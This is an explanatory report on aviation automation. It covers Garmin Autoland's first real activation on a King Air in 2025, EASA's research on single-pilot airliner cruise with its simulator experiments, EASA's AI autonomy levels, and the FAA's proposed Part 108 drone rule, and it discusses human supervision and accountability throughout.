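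Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that crosswind landings were especially hard to program. Test flights began in 2014, and the first fully automatic landing came almost two years later. US and European regulators approved the system in 2020.

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the "AP" key on the autopilot panel. The system also waits up to 10 seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic activation before it begins to steer. Garmin worried more about frightened passengers than about pilots, so the screens show instructions to keep hands and feet off the controls, and a touchscreen lets occupants talk to air traffic controllers without reaching near the disconnect button. If someone cancels Autoland by accident, the display shows how to restart it, according to Garmin's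 2019 announcement on 50skyshades.

### The flight from Aspen

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 pm with two pilots and no passengers. Its planned destination was Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over*. The aircraft was built in 1984, and a workshop had installed Autoland in February 2025.

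The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland selected the airport the crew had been heading for.

Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* reconstructs the radio traffic. On the tower's frequency, a synthetic voice reported "pilot incapacitation" and said the aircraft would land in 19 minutes, although the King Air was two miles south of the airport. It flew a wide circle to the southeast before lining up with the runway. The controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio. He then cleared it to land on any runway, in case someone aboard could hear him, and held other arrivals because the airport was closed.

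Meanwhile, one of the King Air's pilots was talking on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. A corporate pilot nearby heard him say, in the muffled voice of someone wearing an oxygen mask, that they had lost cabin pressure. Another pilot recorded one of the crew saying that they could transmit only on that frequency. Someone else pointed out that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency.

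The aircraft landed safely at 2:19 pm, according to heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Buffalo River then corrected early reports that a pilot was unconscious. It said its crew had left the system on because of cloud, icing, mountains, the unexplained pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency functions. The pilots had watched the system throughout and were ready to take over.

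The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB said it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. Neither agency appears to have published findings, so the public account of the crew's reasoning comes from their employer, which had an interest in defending them.

*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this was still the only recorded real-world activation by mid-October 2026. That count excludes two brief activations in September 2024, described in *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from IFATCA, the international air traffic controllers' federation. After an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas, Autoland activated twice for 10 seconds each time,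 and the pilot landed the jet himself.

One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only half the time would have had a 50% chance of succeeding once in one attempt. Garmin's test landings are better evidence, but they can't show how a crew will behave when the system engages unexpectedly.

### Other traffic, closed runways and lost signals

Autoland avoids known terrain, and it can avoid bad weather if it receives weather data. It has no information about several other dangers, so its safety depends partly on people outside the aircraft.

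| Situation | What Autoland does | Who can make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Another aircraft in the way | Keeps to its route | Controllers and other pilots |
| A vehicle or aircraft on the runway | Lands anyway, with no go-around | The tower, by clearing the runway |
| A closed runway | May choose it, depending on the software version | The tower, if it has enough warning |
| A controller's instruction to turn | Keeps to its route | Controllers, by moving everyone else |
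| Loss of the satellite signal | Flies straight and does not try to land until the signal returns | A conscious pilot |

Newer software reads digital notices of airport closures, but the Civil Aviation Authority warned in 2024 that some aircraft still had older versions. Autoland may also land against the flow of other traffic.

Autoland also does not respond to TCAS advisories, as both the British and US regulators make clear. If TCAS advises an airliner to climb and the Autoland aircraft to descend, the Autoland aircraft carries on as before, and TCAS may have to reverse the airliner's advisory. The controllers' federation mistakenly wrote in 2026 that the system can follow TCAS advisories.

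The 25-second pause helps controllers only a little. At 250 knots the aircraft covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, then starts to turn towards an airport that Autoland has selected.

### Should a capable crew leave it on?

The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". But US rules let the pilot in command depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires, and Buffalo River relied on that authority. The FAA also told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may use the system. The crew's decision was probably lawful, but it is harder to judge whether it was wise.

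Lack of oxygen is a good reason to leave Autoland on at first. It weakens judgement before a person notices, and at 23,000 feet a pilot without a mask can think clearly for only a few minutes. Two pilots who have just put on masks cannot be sure that the oxygen is flowing properly. If they cancel Autoland and then pass out, they will have turned off the protection they need.

The case for taking over gets stronger as the minutes pass. A reader commenting below Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* argued that a capable crew could have turned west, towards lower ground, and descended almost at once. Instead, the reader wrote, the aircraft crossed the mountains at 18,000 feet for ten minutes with no cabin pressure. A King Air's emergency descent normally ends at 15,000 feet, and no official account has explained the difference. The reader's point about the route is fair, but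 the reader's further suggestion that fear and poor training may have effectively incapacitated the pilots is speculation about two people who have not spoken publicly.

The value of leaving Autoland on when a capable crew is aboard depends on how well the crew can supervise it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the crew would crash in one such emergency out of 1,000, and that Autoland, left alone, would crash in one out of 100. Handing over to Autoland then makes the flight ten times as dangerous, unless the pilots can step in when it goes wrong. If they catch nine failures out of ten, the two choices are equally safe.

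The system was difficult to supervise in this case. The manual supplement only outlines the system and doesn't mention that it cannot go around. A pilot who expected it to climb away from a blocked runway might have waited too long to intervene. The Air Current also found it unclear whether any operator had formal training or procedures for pilots who are awake during an activation.

A crew that cancels Autoland can still engage the ordinary autopilot, choose its own route and talk to controllers on a normal frequency, so the choice was also less stark than "all-or-nothing" suggests. The red button remains available if someone feels faint. The best general procedure seems to be to leave Autoland on until both pilots are sure of their oxygen, and then cancel it. But these two pilots were in thick cloud, with ice building up and an unexplained failure, and it is understandable that they didn't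 want to change anything that was working.

### Responsibility while it flies

Under current rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation autonomy, told The Air Current that only people or organisations can be accountable for the result of a task a machine performs. The site concluded that if the King Air had crashed, investigators would almost certainly have faulted the pilots for using Autoland, whether or not the pilots had been given what they needed to supervise it.

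After MCAS, a reasonable rule was that pilots should know about any function whose failure they are expected to correct. Garmin designed Autoland, and wrote its manual, for a cockpit where nobody could correct anything. But once conscious pilots start to supervise the system, Garmin and the operators owe them a description of its limits. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for whole flights, says his company asks what information and control a person needs before they can be held accountable. Garmin told The Air Current that it would learn from those involved in activations and look for improvements.

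If the pilot really is unconscious, nobody aboard can take responsibility for the flight. The manufacturers are responsible for how the system behaves, and controllers for keeping other traffic away from the aircraft as best they can. IFATCA argues that controllers should not be blamed for a loss of separation if they have had no training and each manufacturer's system behaves differently. According to its paper, two European research projects on automatic emergency landings have not settled who is responsible for separation. Until there are international standards, IFATCA's position seems right, provided controllers do what is reasonable with the warning they get.

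### A false statement on the radio

Autoland's messages use fixed wording that includes "pilot incapacitation" even if the pilots are awake, because the software cannot determine their condition. It can detect only outward signs: a fall in cabin pressure, erratic flight, a long period without pilot input, or a press of the red button.

Controllers should still act as if the message were true. The Civil Aviation Authority tells them to assume a medical emergency, and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020) warns them that their calls may go unanswered. Closing a runway and sending an ambulance unnecessarily is much less serious than leaving another aircraft in the plane's path, which could happen if controllers wrongly believed that the crew was in control.

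But a conscious crew can cancel Autoland at any moment and turn elsewhere, so controllers should not treat the message as proof that the aircraft will keep flying itself. The pilots in Colorado tried to explain their situation on the emergency frequency, but IFATCA points out that controllers in many sectors are not required to monitor that frequency, and some cannot.

Better wording, such as "Automatic landing in progress, crew condition unknown", would remove much of the confusion by giving controllers only what the system has detected. A button marked "pilot conscious" could change the broadcast and free a radio for the crew without cancelling the landing. The button would have to be hard for a passenger to press by mistake, and controllers would still need to clear the runway.

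### Why regulators approved it for emergencies first

The October 1999 crash of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart inspired Garmin to develop Autoland. The jet lost cabin pressure, its pilots stopped answering controllers, and it flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. In 2023, a Cessna Citation flew over Washington with its pilot slumped at the controls before crashing, killing four people. The NTSB concluded that lack of oxygen had probably incapacitated everyone aboard, according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Crash That Prompted Panic, Killed 4*.

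Many small aircraft, unlike airliners, have no second pilot to take over if the pilot is incapacitated. Passengers sometimes manage to land, but they can't be relied on to do so. AIN (2026) reports that a passenger landed a King Air in 2024 after the pilot's heart stopped.

Straub described Autoland's job as "post-catastrophic", meaning that the flight has probably already lost its only pilot by the time the system starts. Garmin therefore argued that Autoland needed less redundancy than an airliner's automatic landing system. It considered the airliners' one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures too expensive for small aircraft, many of which also use airports without the radio beams that airliner systems need. Regulators largely agreed, although neither Garmin nor the FAA has said which requirements were relaxed.

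Autoland can be reliable enough for emergencies without being reliable enough for routine landings that nobody monitors. Suppose that a lone pilot collapses once in a million flight hours and that Autoland fails in one landing out of 100, which is a deliberately pessimistic guess. Nearly every collapse would end in a crash without Autoland, or about one crash per million hours. Autoland would reduce that rate to one per 100 million hours. If the same system landed every one-hour flight with nobody watching, it would crash about once every 100 hours.

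The same reasoning applies to Auto GCAS, which acts when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. An emergency system must also do little harm when it activates by mistake, and Autoland's delay and cancel buttons limit that harm as long as a pilot is awake to use them. The argument for lower standards fails when healthy pilots choose Autoland over flying themselves. If they begin to do so regularly, regulators will have to judge it partly as a routine system.

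Pilots had a similar dispute about the whole-aircraft parachute on Cirrus light aircraft. Some criticised others for using it when they might have landed normally, but Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives since 2002, and its use is now widely accepted. Autoland may become accepted in the same way, though its pilot may have half an hour of flying to supervise, whereas a parachute descent leaves almost nothing to supervise.

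Companies are now trying to make full autonomy routine. *Look, Ma, no pilot* (Komando, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Joby Aviation completed a 3,199-mile crossing of the United States with a Cessna Caravan that had no pilot on board, including during taxiing, take-off and landing. Reliable Robotics is designing its Caravan autopilot for everyday use, so it is building the system to meet existing automatic landing standards. The company plans to start with a pilot in the cockpit and later move that pilot to the ground, still in command.

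## The European study of single-pilot cruise: what the second pilot still does

Airliner manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with both at the controls for takeoff and landing. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, calls this "extended minimum-crew operations", or eMCO. A later step, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot on board for the whole flight. In a study EASA published in June 2025, researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre concluded that nobody could yet show either arrangement to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

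### The proposal and the case for it

Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so crew members can take turns sleeping while two stay in the cockpit. On a flight with only two pilots, European guidance lets one of them nap for up to 45 minutes, then allows 20 minutes to wake up fully. In the version of single-pilot cruise the researchers tested, one pilot flies alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time the other needs to wake up and be briefed. The autopilot stays on throughout. If equipment fails or the work becomes too much for one person, the pilot flying calls the other back.

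Manufacturers argue that cockpit automation already does enough to make single-pilot cruise possible, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025). Airbus set out its design aims in a 2022 presentation, summarised in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025). The aircraft should cope with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, give the pilot more help with failures, reduce workload and errors, withstand abnormal events better, and allow a safe toilet break. The pilot's role and responsibilities would stay the same. The researchers received no details of how Airbus or anyone else would achieve these aims.

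The commercial aim is to use fewer pilots on long flights. Covering a flight with two pilots instead of three would save a third of the pilot hours, but only if regulators let two-pilot crews work longer days. Zon and Roelen assumed that limits on flying hours would stay the same, so they expected no such saving. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their report's definition of eMCO, which describes flights made longer by rest on board. Without longer duty days, it is hard to see why an airline would pay for the new equipment and training.

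### How the researchers compared one pilot with two

The team first described how two pilots handle events during cruise, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak, a fire or an unruly passenger. They then worked out what would change in each event if one pilot flew alone while the other slept. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments.

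Because the manufacturers did not disclose the details of their new systems, the researchers could judge only the general concept and today's technology. For some events they had to assume that suitable equipment would exist, such as equipment to make the aircraft automatically follow a resolution advisory from its collision avoidance system.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

In September 2024, nine pairs of pilots each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Niedermeier and Buch (2025) report in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* that the captain left the cockpit after a briefing and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. The captains stayed awake in a briefing room or at the coffee bar and returned to their seats one to four minutes after being called. To imitate grogginess, they had to stay out of all actions and decisions until 15 minutes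 after the call.

The first scenario was a flight to Buenos Aires. Off Portugal, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then became critically ill. Meanwhile, strong winds closed Lisbon, the most likely place to land. Four of the nine pilots called the captain back early because they expected more work, and the other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Most pilots found the work manageable while they were alone, and their median rating for mental demand was 3 out of 10. But one pilot overlooked the closure and diverted toward Lisbon. He noticed his mistake only when he explained his plan to the captain, and they went to Faro instead.

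The second scenario was a flight to San Francisco. One hydraulic system overheated, and the other began losing fluid just as the captain sat down again. The median rating for mental demand rose to 7.9, though two pilots rated it 10, the maximum, and two rated it zero. Seconds after the first failure, one pilot switched the autopilot off by mistake, then switched it back on after a warning sounded.

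In 11 of the 18 runs, the returning captain broke the 15-minute rule, often by helping with landing calculations. Several pilots called the rule artificial. A captain is legally responsible for the flight and is unlikely to sit and watch while a junior colleague struggles with a double failure. The rule also put first officers in an awkward position. One flew on towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain, while waiting for his captain to be allowed to take part.

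Other first officers chose a diversion without waiting for the captain. Niedermeier and Buch's summary lists eight such runs, including four in which the crew later changed the diversion. Their accounts of the separate scenarios include only six such choices and two changes. Not every change corrected a mistake, but the one in the Lisbon case certainly did.

The captains felt well informed soon after they returned. In the hydraulic scenario, their median self-rating for awareness was 46.9 on a scale that goes up to 70, compared with 32.8 for the pilots who had been flying. These ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. In the medical scenario, one returning captain proposed Lisbon without noticing that it had closed.

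A second pilot did not prevent every questionable decision either. Three crews in the hydraulic scenario calculated their landing distance without the engines' thrust reversers, which still worked. That ruled out the nearer airports and pointed them to London, about an hour further away, even though the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had forgotten the reversers or left them out for extra margin. The experiment shows what can go wrong, but not how much more often it would with a single pilot in cruise, because there were only nine crews and no group flew the same events with two pilots throughout.

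### Five crews, a nap and an engine fire

A separate experiment in Braunschweig, reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025), used real sleep. The researchers planned for ten crews, but after ten months of recruiting only five had agreed to take part. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep and flew an A320 simulator. This time the captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity.

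Two crews completed the full 150 minutes. Their captains rated themselves every half hour, and the averages were:

| Time since the simulation began | Sleepiness (1–9) | Workload (1–5) | Boredom (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, as the colleague goes to sleep | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 60 minutes | 8.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 90 minutes | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 120 minutes | 8.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 150 minutes | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
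| 180 minutes, as the colleague returns to duty | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They had no coffee or food, which would have helped, and some kept still or made fewer calls to avoid waking the first officer. One captain said that in an emergency, the pilot who had stayed awake might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

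Researchers woke the other three first officers early by announcing that the destination had closed. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. These crews responded almost as quickly as those whose first officers had been awake for an hour. They pressed the engine's fire button after 1.0 minutes on average, against 0.9, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, against 1.0. But one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to help, so his captain did both jobs.

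Pilots seem able to carry out a drilled response to a clear warning after being woken suddenly, which is mildly encouraging for the manufacturers. The evidence about judgement is much weaker, because the sleepers whose recordings worked had woken from light sleep, in the morning, and the fire made it clear exactly what to do. The study also cannot show how much of the captains' fatigue came from being alone, because none of the five crews flew the same hours with both pilots awake. Marsman, Karwal and Simons (2024), in *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance*, had already searched the literature for evidence on that question and found it lacking.

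### Noticing that the other pilot is unwell

A colleague can easily notice when a pilot collapses. Zon and Roelen put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour. At that rate, it would happen in about one of every 400,000 solo cruises lasting 150 minutes.

Partial incapacitation seems to be far more common than total incapacitation. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report that pilots in the study's survey had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The survey relied on memory and didn't define the term, and many of the answers probably describe tiredness. Even if the figure is ten times too high, a system that detects only a collapsed pilot would miss most cases.

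In a 1971 experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds, to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen set this as the standard for a machine. Software can watch for strange inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time in a quiet cruise. Software could also ask the pilot to press a button, as some trains do, but to match the 90-second average it would have to ask every three minutes, or 50 times in one solo cruise. The prompts would annoy a healthy pilot, and each one missed by accident could wake the other pilot unnecessarily.

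Cameras can measure how long a pilot's eyes stay closed, but sunglasses and changing light may prevent this. Electrodes on the head give better data, but pilots are unlikely to accept them on every flight. Hamann (2026) reviewed brain and eye measurements for use in cockpits and found gaps that researchers still need to close. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but an incapacitated pilot would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo aircraft have no flight attendants. A second pilot can notice sweating or an odd answer and ask a question.

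Even with a perfect detector of pilot incapacitation, the autopilot would still have to keep the aircraft safe, and something would have to stop the sick pilot from interfering with the controls. The resting pilot would then wake up to an emergency with nobody able to explain it.

A pilot alone in the cockpit can also crash the aircraft deliberately. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked his captain out and flew an A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. In response, EASA recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, though it later let airlines decide. Single-pilot cruise would routinely leave one pilot alone for much longer than a toilet break does.

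### Waking up and waiting

The grogginess after waking, called "sleep inertia", can last up to 35 minutes, during which an airliner at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles. People judge their own recovery poorly, so it is risky to let pilots decide when they are ready, as some in the experiments suggested. A fixed delay is safer in theory, but the Munich captains showed that it would not last long in practice. Zon and Roelen instead want guidelines on which decisions a newly woken pilot can safely make.

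A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves no time to follow such guidelines. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen may be able to act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time.

The pilot flying may also need a toilet break. A pilot alone at the controls has to stay strapped in, and a solo cruise lasts two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits. Some medical conditions make that interval much shorter and harder to predict. A pilot who cannot wait has to hand the aircraft to a colleague who may still be groggy.

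Shorter single-pilot periods would relieve the pilot flying but give the other pilot less rest. The first officers in Braunschweig took about 14 minutes to fall asleep and had to be awake 20 minutes before returning to duty. A 90-minute period would leave them less than an hour of sleep, compared with nearly two hours in a 150-minute period.

### Tasks a machine can do and checks it cannot yet make

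A machine could take over much of the second pilot's work. The rest is checking the first pilot or the automation, which is harder to replace.

| The second pilot's job | Type | Possible replacement | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an emergency descent | Task | Automatic descent | The other pilot still has to confirm that it is working |
| Calculating landing distance after a failure | Task | Software that reads the failures from the aircraft | Choices such as whether to count on the reversers |
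| Finding somewhere to land | Task | Software that compares weather, runways and damage | A tired pilot may accept a poor suggestion |
| Spotting a wrong autopilot setting | Check | Comparison with an instruction sent by data link | Controllers still give many instructions by voice |
| Stopping the wrong switch from being pressed | Check | A lock that blocks actions inconsistent with the fault | Faults the software misidentifies |
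| Noticing a drowsy or confused colleague | Check | Cameras, prompts and analysis of inputs | Subtle impairment |
| Questioning a bad plan | Check | A second opinion from software | Situations the designers did not foresee |

Machines can make some of these checks well. A warning flagged the autopilot mistake in Munich at once, perhaps sooner than a colleague would have. But a warning works only if a designer has anticipated the mistake. The pilot who chose Lisbon had broken no rule that the aircraft's software was monitoring.

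He might have missed the closure again if he had checked his own work. If a pilot makes one serious planning mistake in every 100 diversions, a colleague who catches nine out of ten reduces that to one in 1,000. A pilot who rereads the plan with the same wrong idea in mind may catch only half, which leaves one in 200. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the cause of the first mistake can also spoil the check.

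Automating more tasks could increase the need for checks and would not reduce it. Every new automatic function gives the remaining pilot something else to supervise, and experiments since the 1990s have tended to find that people lose awareness when automation selects the action for them. With two pilots, one can deal with a failure while the other watches the aircraft and the colleague. A lone pilot has to deal with the failure and watch the aircraft at the same time, during the hours when tiredness and boredom are worst.

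### Unions, manufacturers and the next cockpit

Pilots' unions have campaigned against both solo cruise and single-pilot flights. They argue that the second pilot is a safeguard in every emergency, including those nobody planned for, and that the main reason to remove one is to save money. Unions have jobs to protect, but the pilots in the simulators raised practical objections that don't depend on that. First officers said they would hesitate to wake a captain for what might turn out to be nothing. If regulators extended duty hours, waking the captain could also leave the crew without enough rest to reach the destination legally. Pilots in both roles worried that junior pilots would learn less from senior ones if they spent much of each flight apart.

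*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) reports that EASA limited publicity for the study because the subject had become so sensitive. The agency had the team stop promoting its own website and kept it away from public conferences. Airbus, Embraer, Dassault and the international and European pilots' associations were consulted. Limiting publicity probably kept the discussions calmer, but it also meant less outside scrutiny of the experiments while they could still be changed.

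Manufacturers can fairly reply that the study did not test the cockpit they plan to build. The A350 pilots said the double hydraulic failure was much easier to handle than it would have been on an older Airbus, mainly because the autopilot kept working. Software could have flagged the closed airport and entered the failures into the landing calculation. If such systems worked as intended, they would prevent some of the mistakes made in Munich.

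EASA accepts part of this argument and limits its conclusion to current cockpit designs and the research done so far. It now plans to focus on "smart cockpit" technology, including systems that monitor alertness and reduce workload. It plans to require proof that this technology helps in normal two-pilot flights before considering smaller crews.

This order is sensible because, with two pilots aboard, engineers can compare a drowsiness detector with what the other pilot noticed, and a missed warning is unlikely to be fatal. Those flights will not show how a pilot copes with two and a half hours alone, so engineers would still need to run further tests later. The finding that nobody can demonstrate equal safety puts the burden of proof on those who want the change, though it doesn't prove that solo cruise is dangerous. Placing the burden there seems right because two-pilot flying is already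 very safe and passengers would gain little.

### Small jets and the Citation exemptions

Pilots already fly many small jets alone. European and US regulators allow this in aircraft such as the Pilatus PC-24 and HondaJet, provided certain equipment, including an autopilot, is working. Small jets carry fewer people than large airliners, and regulators accept a lower standard of safety for small aircraft. Operators of large airliners therefore cannot simply adopt the same rules and claim equal safety.

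A second pilot can prevent deaths when the other pilot is incapacitated. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989, when 32 cases of incapacitation on charter and other on-demand flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed the aircraft safely in every one. The data are old, and an emergency landing system such as Garmin's might now save some lone pilots and their passengers.

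The two researchers conclude that an airliner with only one pilot for the whole flight would have to be able to fly almost entirely by itself. If the pilot collapsed during take-off, the aircraft would have to detect this almost instantly, abort or continue the take-off, choose an airport and land. The pilot's main job would then be to make decisions in unforeseen situations, after hours with little to do. A pilot on the ground could help, but only while the data link worked, and might be just as bored.

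In the United States, the FAA had also allowed specially trained pilots to fly certain older Cessna Citations alone, although these business jets were certified for two pilots. In September 2026 it withdrew those exemptions, and the industry reasonably asked to see the data behind the decision. The FAA would need to compare accident rates per flight hour with one pilot and with two, in similar aircraft and conditions, because a longer list of single-pilot accidents might only mean that such flights are more common. Including newer Citations certified for one pilot could show whether any added risk comes from flying alone or from doing so in a cockpit designed for two. Manufacturers who say that one pilot is enough should meet the same standard of evidence.

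### EASA's levels for artificial intelligence

Some of the equipment that might replace a second pilot, such as a camera that recognises drowsiness, would probably use machine learning. EASA (2026) sorts artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation into three levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person, and at level 2 the two work as a team. Level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the human user may be somewhere else or absent.

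In November 2025 the agency proposed rules for levels 1 and 2 in NPA 2025-07. In June 2026 it released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which adds level 3 and covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning (software learning by trial and reward). The consultation closed on 12 August. The concept paper is technical guidance and does not by itself permit anyone to fly without a pilot.

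The levels apply to functions, not whole aircraft. Issue 02, from 2024, classifies an AI system by whether it gathers or analyses information, supports a decision, or decides and acts in a particular task. This resembles the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, and it avoids giving an entire vehicle one label, a practice the Defense Science Board criticised. An ordinary autopilot that follows fixed formulas is not AI in this sense and needs no level, however much authority it has.

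Issue 02 also links each level to the user's power to override the system. The user keeps full authority at level 1 and in the "cooperation" half of level 2, where the system carries out decisions that the user directs. In the other half, "collaboration", the system can decide and act under supervision, and the user has partial authority. At level 3 the user can step in only when the system raises an alert, or not at all.

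Software that ranks airports for a pilot to choose from would be at level 1. If it chose the airport and flew there while the pilot supervised, it would be at level 2. If that pilot passed out while the other pilot was asleep, the software would be operating at level 3 until someone reached the controls. Level 2 approval would not be enough for those minutes, when solo cruise most needs the system.

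An autonomy level also describes the user's formal authority. At level 2 the user is supposed to supervise, but after 90 minutes alone, the two captains in Braunschweig rated their sleepiness at 8.5 out of 9. A manufacturer that counts the pilot's override as a safeguard should have to show that the pilot will be alert enough to use it.

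## The proposed US drone rule, Part 108: people who oversee flights and do not steer them

EASA wants more evidence before it lets one pilot fly an airliner alone in cruise. The FAA has proposed a rule for drones under which nobody would steer them, and some models would not need anyone to watch them.

The FAA (2025) published the proposal, which would become Part 108 of the US aviation regulations, on 7 August 2025. It covers flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the operator cannot see the drone. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies could fly drones under the rule for package delivery, crop work, surveying and public safety, at or below 400 feet, and some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds. The White House was still reviewing the final version in early December 2026. Its contents are not public, so the final terms may differ from those described below.

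### What the supervisor and the coordinator may do

Part 108 would make a company responsible for each flight, rather than a pilot as under older rules. The company would appoint an operations supervisor, who would have final authority over the safety and security of all its drones but wouldn't operate them. Flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require an FAA pilot certificate.

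The proposed "simplified user interaction" requirement would take steering away from the coordinator. According to the FAA's explanation, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), manufacturers could not provide a stick, yoke, throttle, rudder pedals or the joystick controller that hobbyists use. They could provide buttons, knobs or a touchscreen, but only for simple commands such as changing airspeed, altitude or heading.

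The coordinator could set targets for the guidance layer but could not control any of the loops nested beneath it. The drone would have to keep itself stable through rough weather and equipment failures, according to the training company Pilot Institute.

Some drones might fly without a coordinator. The fact sheet lists both jobs as required for companies that hold an operating certificate, but the FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) calls for coordinators only where the aircraft's design makes them necessary. The manufacturer would specify whether a coordinator is needed in its operating instructions, subject to the FAA's approval.

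A coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the specific model within the previous 12 months, but would not need a medical certificate. Duty could last up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. That is a long time to watch flights on which little happens, and the captains in Braunschweig became sleepy under such conditions.

### How Part 107 differs

Since 2016, most commercial drone pilots in the United States have flown under Part 107, which covers drones under 55 pounds. A certificated remote pilot is responsible for the flight and must keep the drone in sight to see and avoid other aircraft. Someone without a certificate may handle the controls only under the direct supervision of a remote pilot who can "immediately take direct control", as the rule is quoted by Rupprecht Law.

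| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the flight | A remote pilot | A company, through its supervisor |
| Proof of competence | FAA written exam | Company training and five hours on the model |
| Avoiding other aircraft | The pilot's eyes | Onboard equipment and data services |
| Manual steering | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Heaviest drone | Under 55 lb | 1,320 lb |

The FAA describes the change as moving responsibility "from humans to systems and from individuals to organizations". It argues that pilots of crewed aircraft look out for traffic, talk to controllers and monitor instruments, while a highly automated drone has nobody on board to do these tasks and little need for constant attention.

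Companies can already fly drones beyond the pilot's sight if the FAA waives part of the existing rules. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the trade group AUVSI counted more than 657 active waivers, 88 per cent more than a year earlier. Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline company that needs 20 waivers to keep its inspections going. Part 108 could replace them with a single certificate, but the FAA would also stop issuing new waivers of this kind under Part 107. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry groups complained that the proposal gives companies with waivers no clear way to move to the new rule.

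### One delivery, from launch to return

Take a winged drone that carries a parcel 8 km to a house, lowers it on a cord and flies home. The proposal and existing delivery technology suggest roughly this division of work:

| Event | What normally deals with it | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Company procedures and software checks | Hold or cancel the flight |
| Gusts | The drone's inner loop | Nothing directly; change height or end the flight |
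| Route | A planned path, checked against other drones' plans | Change heading, height or speed |
| Nearby aircraft | Automatic detection and avoidance | Order a turn or a new height, if there is time |
| Lost radio link | A procedure stored on the drone | Nothing to that drone; warn controllers and hold other launches |
| Low battery | Onboard limits that trigger a return or landing | Order an earlier return or landing |

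Before launch, the company has to check airspace restrictions and identify hazards along the route. It also shares its "operational intent", a set of airspace blocks, each with a start and end time. Software compares these blocks with those of other drones and changes the plan if they overlap. During the flight, another function checks that the drone stays inside its blocks. A company can run these services itself or buy them from an automated data service provider, which the FAA would regulate under a separate new rule, Part 146.

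The plan does not cover crewed aircraft, whose pilots do not file such plans. To avoid them, the drone monitors position broadcasts and manoeuvres by itself, much as a drone with ACAS Xu would.

Wind makes the battery harder to manage than it looks from a percentage on a screen. Say the drone has an airspeed of 25 m/s and its battery lasts 20 minutes at that speed. With an 8 m/s tailwind, it reaches the house in four minutes. Hovering to lower the parcel uses as much energy as three minutes of cruising, and the return against the wind takes just under eight minutes. That leaves about five minutes in reserve.

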